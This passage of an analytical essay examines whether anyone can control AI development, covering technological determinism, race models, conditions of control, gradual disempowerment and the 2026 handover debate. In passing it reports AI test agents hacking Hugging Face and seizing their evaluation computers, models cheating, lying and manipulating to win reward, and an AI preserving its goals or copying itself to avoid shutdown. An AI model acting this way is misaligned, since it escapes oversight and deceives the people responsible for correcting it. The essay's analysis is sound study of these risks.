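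The declared aim isn't essential either. Companies sell coding agents to ordinary software firms, and the same agents write code for AI researchers. A developer that cared only about those customers would still automate much of its own research, which is all premise 2 requires. But calling the result an "accident" also suggests that nobody could have prevented it, which doesn't follow. A developer that goes ahead because it expects its rivals to go ahead faces a coordination problem, and people sometimes solve those. To rule out a solution here, someone would have to show that no one can opt out.

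### The case that no one can opt out

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic or under competitive pressure, leaving people little choice about its course. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. That remark is about how technology affects society, but Premise 2 depends more on what determines how technology develops.

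The economist Robert Heilbroner took up both questions in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?". He thought technology advances in a fairly fixed order. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that technology seldom leaps far beyond existing knowledge, and that forecasters can often say roughly what comes next. But he thought technology's power over society belonged to a particular period, when capitalism had set technical change loose and the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary, which implies that people could outgrow technological determinism.

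Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, was less hopeful. In *The Technological Society* (1954) he used "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether in factories, administration or propaganda. Once measurement shows that one method is more efficient than another, he argued, there is no choice left to make, and whoever announces the decision is only recording the result. He also thought that technique augments itself. Countless people make small improvements, each of which makes others possible in neighbouring fields, and the total grows geometrically without anyone planning it. Ellul wrote this more than a decade before Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. His argument about choice has a gap, because a method is efficient only for some purpose. The cheapest way to make steel may pollute a river, and people still have to decide whether they want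 cheap steel or a clean river.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist, examined such ideas in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and thought "determinism" was often the wrong word. He described technological drift, in which people make limited choices for limited ends, and the side effects accumulate until society reaches a state that nobody chose. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, an electricity company with spare power stations may try to persuade its customers to use more electricity. Drift is unguided, but that doesn't imply that people who noticed it would be unable to stop.

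The best-known evidence for a fixed course is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives some examples. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day.

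In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce a similar pattern. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four, which is close to the counts in Merton's collection, where 17 discoveries had four discoverers. But 368 apples will have no hands on them. If invention works like this, duplicates are common even though people miss, for now, more than a third of the discoveries within reach.

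Simultaneous invention shows that a single inventor is rarely essential. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones. But simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about whether a whole society could decline an invention, since Bell and Gray worked in the same country, knew the same physics and hoped to sell to the same telegraph industry. Barnett and colleagues therefore also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years and that also had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army.

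The same comparison also shows differences. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there built carts, and the Inca ran a large empire with knotted cords instead of written records. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects premodern cases like these and argues that technology could have developed in more ways than people tend to assume, but also asks how much such cases reveal about modern technology. A determinist can fairly reply that carts are of little use without horses or oxen to pull them, but then the course of technology depends on local circumstances.

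Even if discoveries came in a fixed order, people could still turn one down. Determinists need a mechanism to explain why technologies would be adopted anyway, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one in 2015 under the name military–economic adaptationism. States and companies can refuse a useful technology, but those that do tend to lose wars or customers to those that adopt it. After a while mostly adopters are left, whether or not anyone likes the world they make. Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* describes how this could work among firms. Firms cannot know the best procedures in advance, so they rely on habit and guesswork. Those that guess badly fail, and the routines of successful ones spread.

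There is some evidence that competition pushes states to adopt new technology. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) reports that countries adopt it to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that they have adopted it faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns shows what can happen when this pressure is low. The shoguns unified the country around 1600, restricted gunmaking and let firearms stagnate for more than two centuries, which they could do safely until American warships arrived in 1853. If the pressure depends on how states compete, a change in world politics could reduce it.

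Barnett and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all the work in the economy, and they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but never keep it from the valley floor. They argue that AI which merely assists people will lose to AI which replaces them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Any nation that declined such AI would quickly fall far behind. (The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.)

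Barnett and colleagues argue that people cannot forgo a technology with overwhelming advantages, but they allow that people may be able to delay or regulate it. That leaves people more control than the image of the stream suggests, because a ten-year delay could determine who gets the technology first and what safeguards exist by then.

### The case for choice

Sociologists who study how particular technologies develop tend to doubt that technology follows a single course. In 1984, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an approach called the social construction of technology, using the bicycle as an example. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while many women and older people thought it dangerous because it could throw riders over the handlebars. Designers tried many alternatives. Racing cyclists laughed at air-filled tyres until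 they saw bicycles fitted with them win races, and the tyres then caught on. Nobody could have calculated the best bicycle in advance, because riders disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

Dafoe thought both schools could be right at different scales. Riders settled the size of bicycle wheels, but once rubber and steel tubing were cheap, some popular form of personal transport was probably going to spread. If so, much of the dispute about AI is over which choices are details that people can settle. Barnett and colleagues think competition will determine whether AI assists people or replaces them. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, thinks people can still influence this. He takes renewable energy as his model and proposes developing AI that keeps people involved to the point where it can compete with AI that doesn't. Governments did help make solar power cheap,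 which is encouraging. But a solar panel supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas an AI system that has to wait for a person may get less done. Drago's plan looks most promising where customers want a person's judgment for its own sake.

*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that determinists treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. It grants that humanity isn't a very coherent agent today, but argues that the trend is towards more deliberate large-scale action, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its path through the technology tree. Heilbroner similarly thought that the institutions for guiding technology were still at an early stage. This is little reassurance if those institutions need a century to mature and the acceleration takes two years.

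Past cases of people refusing a technology are better evidence than metaphors or trends. Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that people have slowed or avoided many tempting technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified crops and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Ethics committees, regulators and public distaste caused much of this restraint, often without any agreement between rivals.

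Biologists have also restrained themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that spliced DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Regulators later relaxed the rules as the experiments came to look safer. The biologists slowed their research, but this was unusually easy because the field was small, relied on public money and had hardly any industry behind it.

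Editing human embryos to make inheritable changes is closer to a technology that people have refused. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. Dozens of countries prohibit the practice. His experiment did not start a race, though the refusal may not last, since American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to research embryo editing.

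Barnett and colleagues respond to cases like these by arguing that human cloning, their own example, would take decades to give anyone an advantage because the clone has to grow up, and that people could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas. They argue that the proper test is a technology that does something nothing else can, such as the nuclear weapon, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit its spread. They add that Britain failed to keep the designs of its industrial machines at home in the early nineteenth century, and that American efforts to restrict strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

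This narrows determinism to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages. The rule is plausible, but whenever people refuse a technology, a determinist can decide afterwards that its advantages were not overwhelming. A fair test would have to rate the advantages before people accept or refuse the technology. AI that could do all of a company's research would rate very high.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from nuclear technology. Countries raced to build weapons, but not power stations, because a reactor accident hurts mainly the country that has it. They think civilian AI is more like the power station, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. They also point out that companies in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, among other industries, have often competed by neglecting safety, and that these races ended when regulation made companies bear the costs of their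 accidents. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo reportedly had the most cautious culture and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media went worse, partly because the harm a feed does is hard to prove.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for products that people can see failing, and weaker for the early stages of a runaway. A company that automates its own research uses AI internally, so it has no customers to persuade and faces few of the delays that slow adoption elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about this stage because they expect most of the benefits and risks to come from deployment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, grants that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this is no reason to think AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

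### The race as a game

Whether a competitor can reasonably opt out depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to automate their research or hold back. The table shows each company's payoff, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. Going ahead is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both go ahead and each gets 1, when each could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking it. Neither company has to be foolish or malicious to bring about a result that both dislike, and in this sense the result is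 unguided.

Suppose the payoff for joint restraint rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because both companies now place more value on getting there safely. If B goes ahead, A should still go ahead. But if B holds back, A now gets 5 by holding back and only 4 by going ahead. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 5p on average, and going ahead is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, so A should hold back if p is above one half. This is an assurance game, in which both companies will hold back if each is confident enough that the other will. In the original game, holding back was worth only 3p, which is always less than 3p + 1, so A should have gone ahead however confident it was that B would hold back.

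The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will hold back. If any one of nine rivals can spoil the restraint, and they decide independently, the company has to think each is about 93% likely to hold back before the chance that all nine do so exceeds one half.

Talk of inevitability can lower p by itself. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifesto-style texts from people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress and people who focus on AI's present harms. They concluded that all three camps present AI's course as predetermined and so narrow the policies that people consider. Their evidence is mixed, since in these texts the camp that fears extinction calls for an international "off switch" and the camp focused on present harms defends a right to refuse harmful technology. But they are right that such beliefs have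 effects. In an assurance game, a company that thinks its rivals are unstoppable has a good reason to go ahead, and if enough companies go ahead for this reason, their belief becomes true.

A penalty can also end the race. In the original game, a fine of 2 for going ahead cuts the payoff for going ahead alone from 4 to 2, and makes holding back the best choice whatever the other company does. Safety regulation did something similar for steamboats, and arms-control treaties attempt it between states. Repetition can also help. Suppose the companies play the original game again and again, and each holds back only until the other goes ahead. A company that goes ahead gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Holding back is the better choice as long as each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. Repetition is less likely to help in a runaway acceleration,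 because whoever crosses the threshold first may gain a lead so large that there is no next round.

People disagree about these numbers. Those who hold the dominance doctrine think the winner will control what it builds, which justifies a 4 for the lone runner. If the extinction camp is right, the lone runner gets nothing worth having, and a company that believed this would hold back even if its rivals did not. Frontier developers paused some of their training in 2026, so they have not always thought going ahead was their best move.

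### The number of rivals and what they know

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman replaced the choice between running and holding back with a choice of how careful to be. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

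Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. The cost is the added danger in cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n, since each team wins one time in n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of rivals or their enmity rises. It rises with μ, because precautions matter less to the outcome when teams differ more in capability.

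If all capabilities are public, the leading team only has to deter the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and its safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worth the danger as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. A smaller lead therefore makes disaster more likely. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%.

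When μ is 2, differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. With that value and an e of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

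Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. The other two are harder to rank. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if everything is public. More rivals can also reduce the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then take the big risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

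The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that teams judge the danger correctly and that nobody outside the race can intervene. Waymo's success suggests that the first assumption can fail, at least where customers and regulators can observe accidents. The second may be too optimistic, since a team that underestimates the danger would take even fewer precautions than the model predicts.

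Companies in an assurance game need to know whether their rivals are holding back, while the harm in this model comes from knowing how capable the rivals are. An inspector could in principle report that a company has kept its safety commitments without revealing how advanced its models are. In practice it may be hard to report one without the other, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust. Publishing capabilities also doesn't always make a race worse. Among teams that already know where they stand, a leader that learned it was far ahead could be more cautious, and one that learned the runner-up had nearly caught up would have less room for caution.

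## What it would mean for someone to be in control

Even if every rival in such a race agreed to be careful, someone would still have to direct what they built. Control requires an identifiable agent who can see what is happening, understands it, has effective ways to change it, and has the time and the will to use them. Fermi's team met all of these conditions in 1942. Other cases show that control can fail when a single condition is missing, even if most of the others hold.

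Nobody controls antibiotic resistance. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria. Doctors can measure the resistance, know what causes it, and can slow it by prescribing fewer antibiotics. But millions of doctors, patients and farmers decide separately how to use antibiotics, and nobody has authority over all of them.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators could not see what was happening. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. They assumed it was shut, decided that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators did not understand how their reactor would respond. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, which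 drove the control rods into the reactor. Because of the state the reactor was in, the rods' graphite ends raised the power at first instead of lowering it, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

In 2010 BP could watch through an underwater camera as oil poured from its broken well in the Gulf of Mexico. It badly wanted to stop the flow, but the device for sealing the well had failed, and engineers needed 87 days to close it by other means. The trading firm Knight Capital was able to switch off its faulty software in August 2012, but took about 45 minutes to do so and by then had lost more than $400 million. The companies that sold leaded petrol in America from the 1920s had plenty of time to stop. They knew that lead was poisonous and that workers making the additive had died, but the product was profitable and they sold it for decades.

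With AI, different agents may meet different conditions for being in control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes developers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Each company can restrain its own models but not its rivals' models, so it has less reason to restrain its own.

Understanding may be the hardest condition to meet. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks the difficulty would remain even if the AI wanted supervision. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he compares it to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view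 about dinner or a walk, but it can't understand the choice between two countries, and even after the move it won't know what the alternative was.

*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* defines "meaningful human control" by five properties: people can comprehend the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. This list covers well what people must understand and be able to do, but not who those people are or whether they want to act. An AI system could have all five properties even if the company that owns it never intervenes.

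### What resembles control

Influence is the ability to change an outcome without choosing it. A voter influences an election, and so does bad weather.

Owning something doesn't guarantee control over it either. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI had not chosen the attack. According to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the agents took over the computers running their own evaluation in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would unfold.

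The power to stop a process is closer to control. A passenger who can pull a train's emergency brake can prevent some disasters but can't choose the destination. People disagree about whether anyone has such a brake for AI. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira told the security expert Zack Korman that he could not see anyone able to stop all the AI companies. Korman replied that someone at another company might raise the alarm, and that the American president could then order drone strikes. Even if that worked, it would not let the president choose what people build instead.

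Someone can also control a process by setting its starting conditions, without steering it afterward. A gunner, for example, aims a shell but can't turn it in flight. This kind of control depends on prediction. If the gunner misjudges the wind, he still causes the explosion, but he hasn't chosen where it happens.

This distinction helps explain Yudkowsky's claim, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), that the future of life from Earth may depend mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass the threshold of self-improvement. The claim assumes that this AI would get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and that it would keep its preferences as it improved. It would have a reason to keep them, since an AI that wants something can expect to get less of it if its successor wants something else. If both assumptions are true, the AI itself would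 meet the conditions of control, and its developers' last chance to determine the outcome would have been when they shaped its preferences.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, distinguishes controlling an AI's motivations from controlling its options. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he wants AIs to have motivations that prevent them from going rogue even when they could succeed. In Yudkowsky's scenario, people could no longer restrict the AI's options, so they would have to rely entirely on its motivations.

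*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, cites the board game Go as evidence of how quickly a lead could develop. In about a year, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. This shows that human ability is not a natural stopping point. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this in 2008, expected improvements to spread among many teams, as they have in most industries. If so, the first system to pass the threshold would be one influence among many.

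### The effect of delay

Suppose capability doubles every T months, and an agent needs D months to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. In that time, capability grows by a factor of 2^(D/T). The table compares a response that takes 18 months with one that takes three.

| Capability doubles every | Growth during an 18-month decision | Growth during a 3-month decision |
|---|---|---|
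| 12 months | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 64 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | about 262,000 times | 8 times |

If capability doubles every month, an agent has to act within six weeks to limit growth to the 2.8 times in the top row. Eighteen months is quick for a major law. The EU's AI Act entered into force 40 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Capability would grow tenfold in that time if it doubled once a year, and about 10,000-fold if it doubled every three months. Some of this delay is deliberate. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public is supposed to want something before the government does it.

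The formula assumes that the doubling time stays fixed, but in a runaway acceleration it shrinks. With Ho and Whitfill's figures, software quality would double about 11 times during a decision that took 18 months, growing by a factor of roughly 1,900. If every doubling took 4.5 months like the first, it would double only 4 times, growing by a factor of 16. Physical limits would probably keep the gap from becoming this large, but an agent that planned its response around the current pace would still be too slow.

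The calculation leaves out preparation, which could make D much shorter. A government can pass a law today that takes effect when a specified test result appears. This works only for problems that somebody foresaw well enough to write a trigger for. AI could also shorten D by monitoring systems, drafting rules and checking compliance, but control requires the agent to see and understand what is happening, and it would then depend on AI for both.

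Danger also does not necessarily grow in proportion to capability. Software that becomes 64 times as efficient can do the same work with a sixty-fourth of the computing power, but it does not become 64 times as hard to govern. Some decisions remain effective as capability grows. An order to cut the power to a data centre works equally well on a weak system and a strong one, provided the strong one has not copied itself elsewhere or persuaded someone to leave the power on. However, a rule that specifies which tests a model must pass may be out of date before it takes effect.

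### Losing control without a rebellion

People could lose control to an AI that deceives its developers or resists shutdown, but they could also lose it while every system does roughly what its users ask. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to make a city safe, and easier to train it to make people say they are satisfied than to help them live well. As AI gets better at hitting measurable targets, organisations that use it outperform those that rely on human judgment. The results may also be good for a while, because hitting the targets mostly serves the goals behind them.

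A measure stops tracking its goal when AI systems find ways to improve the measure without serving the goal. A police department's figures could keep improving because its AI had learned to discourage people from reporting crimes. Officials might notice and add a new measure, which would help until the systems found a way around that too. Christiano thought that human reasoning would eventually be unable to compete with manipulation refined by constant trial and error, and that people would lose any real ability to influence where society was going. Officials could still act, but their measures would no longer show them what was happening, just as the instruments at Three Mile Island failed to show the operators.

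Christiano's 2026 lectures supply some evidence for this mechanism. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He is also much more worried than he used to be about an open takeover, and puts the chance of one at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Models cheating in a laboratory is still far from a society whose statistics all no longer reflect reality, partly because crime victims and hospital patients can contradict a false report.

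*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function, and that AI could remove this need. The resulting loss of control would not depend on faulty measures.

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* uses an imaginary hammer manufacturer to show how this could change. Robots make hammers much faster than the company's workers, and AI agents can run the business side. If the same happens across the economy, people earn a smaller share of total income, and production follows the demands of whoever controls the rest.

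Culture has depended on people to invent ideas and pass them on, so an idea that ruined everyone who adopted it tended not to last. If AI systems produce and select most of what people read and hear, ideas can spread without benefiting people. States have also needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given citizens bargaining power. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines has less reason to listen to them. This already happens to a lesser degree in some oil-rich states, which can fund themselves without taxing the public much.

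Each system can also weaken people's control over the others. Automated companies could use their wealth to lobby for favourable laws, and those laws could speed up automation, while a culture shaped by AI might make both seem normal. People might try to use the state to correct the economy and find that the state now depends on the companies it is supposed to restrain. Kulveit and colleagues thought the loss of control could become permanent. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz calls this the baseline outcome even if developers succeed at alignment, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long. The claim about survival needs a further argument, since a group can be powerless without anyone having a reason to harm it.

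Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Kulveit and colleagues that he doubted people would lose power in this way if developers could make individual AI systems behave as intended at little extra cost. A person with a loyal and very capable AI adviser could ask it whether a trend threatened her interests and what to do about it. Greenblatt was more worried that some people would use such systems to seize power from others. People might also keep their influence as shareholders and voters after they stop being useful as workers, as pensioners do now.

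Loyal advisers would greatly help people see and understand what was happening, but they would not automatically supply an agent able to act for everyone. A company director's adviser could correctly tell her both that universal automation would leave people powerless and that her company would go bankrupt if it alone refused to automate. Advisers might help rivals negotiate and verify an agreement, in which case Greenblatt's reply would succeed, but they would have to do so while governments could still enforce one. The comparison with pensioners has a similar weakness, because the states that protect pensioners' property and votes still need the working population.

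### The handover debate

A handover happens when people let AI systems take over decisions that people now make, up to and including how society is governed. In late 2026 executives and researchers argued publicly about whether AI companies were heading toward this. The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo had moved to San Francisco and found that many people there saw rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would be willing to tell a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was aligned, and when most of humanity would have consented.

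Ball, in *The Silent Consensus*, describes how a handover of control could happen without anyone planning it. If AI can run every part of a company and human involvement only slows it down, the owners have a strong incentive to give up control. Each decision to delegate makes sense, but together they could end what he calls human primacy, humanity's position as the main actor on Earth. He says the consensus, which many accept with regret, is that this outcome is inevitable or hard to avoid. Ball rejects that consensus. He bases people's claim to primacy on the civilisation they have built and inherited rather than on intelligence, in which he expects machines to surpass them, and argues that a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgment. He admits it is hard to describe how people would stay in control alongside vastly superhuman machines.

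On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some authority to superintelligent systems, and that critics associated this view with Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Supporters of delegation compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

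Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his view that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his full post at length. In it, he compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He thought the argument against autocracy applied to AI "word for word". He distinguished this from letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thought this kind of automation would save many lives, but that people might want to limit it in some areas, including recursive self-improvement.

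Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in November that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". In The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, he calls it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future. Amodei complained that some AI executives repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. A company could share Altman's goal while selling agents that gradually undermine it.

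Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, also oppose a handover. According to Mowshowitz, Leike denied and disavowed the consensus that Ball described. Barak suggested using aligned AI systems to monitor others and stay ahead of misaligned ones, so that none of those becomes capable enough to endanger the world. He also thought that people would quickly lose control on the current path. Mowshowitz reads the proposal as needing a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak did not know a good way to set or enforce one.

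Mowshowitz defends Amodei against the charge of secretly favouring a handover. He notes that Amodei's post matches his other public statements, and that anyone who uses a coding agent already delegates some decisions. But Mowshowitz wonders what democratic control would mean in practice, and thinks most AI companies have no plan for keeping it. He thinks that, apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative to a handover is either worse or too unstable to last.

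Some people openly defend a handover. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, argues that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. On this view, keeping people in control could be worse, because it might preserve their current moral mistakes. This would be a weak kind of starting-condition control, because people would choose how the AI reasons but not what it concludes, and they might not be able to predict its conclusions.

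Whether people keep control after delegating decisions depends largely on whether they can take those decisions back. A patient can't judge each movement of a surgeon's knife, but she can see whether she recovers, and she can choose another surgeon next time. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates but can change the banks' mandates by law. Amodei's position is consistent with this kind of delegation. Alexander's instruction to a godlike AI would not be, unless the AI chose to give the power back.

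However, delegating enough tasks to AI can amount to handing over government. Suppose AI systems gather a ministry's evidence, draft its policies, predict their effects and check the results. The minister can still refuse to sign, but she has no independent way to decide when she should. Anthropic has said it doesn't expect it to be safe for its AI, Claude, to build successive frontier models without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, calls this phrase the weak point in Amodei's position, because engineers increasingly rely on AI to check AI. A formal right to take a decision back gives little control to someone who can't tell when to use it, or who can't use it without shutting down hospitals and power stations.

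### Whether anyone was ever in control

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that people have this kind of control to lose. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he asks who "we" are. He thinks the idea of 7.8 billion people jointly controlling anything is absurd, and he doubts that engineers, investors or politicians control technology on everyone's behalf. He compares steering technology to driving a car while the map changes with every turn.

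After 40 years of writing software, Lee came to think that existing tools, languages and libraries had shaped his programs more than his own decisions had. He calls the opposite belief "digital creationism" and prefers a Darwinian account, in which engineers produce variations and their surroundings determine which ones survive. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who observed that Breton fishermen copy their boats from other boats. Badly made boats sink and nobody copies them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have designed Facebook in the same sense.

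He says people are not losing control of technology, because they never had it. He thinks small pushes such as incentives, penalties and education can still change its course, but he expects bans on particular technologies to fail. He overstates the case. After 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers largely stopped making them. An identifiable group of states controlled that part of chemistry, even though nobody controlled all of it.

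Ball accepts that no "we" decides what happens to the world, but he replies that people collectively still have primacy, because no other species seriously competes with them for control over resources. In Lee's account, people build the boats, sail them and choose which to copy, so technologies have had to suit at least some people to spread. AI systems could come to design products, use them and select the next versions. People would then lose an influence they have always had, whether or not anyone was in control.

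## Whether the developers can steer it

The people who build AI are best placed to keep that influence. Frontier developers decide how much computing power to buy, which models to train and what to release. They know their systems better than any regulator does, and they can act faster, since a company can stop a training run in an afternoon while a major law takes years to pass.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, makes the fullest case for relying on the developers. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks they can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. If he is right, premise 3 is false, because somebody has the means, the time and the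 motive to direct the acceleration.

One careful company can't make its rivals careful, so Amodei adds a mechanism he calls the "race to the top": a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition spreads it. He doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He reports a similar effect among customers and in the media, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. In the race game, the race to the top would raise the payoff for holding back.

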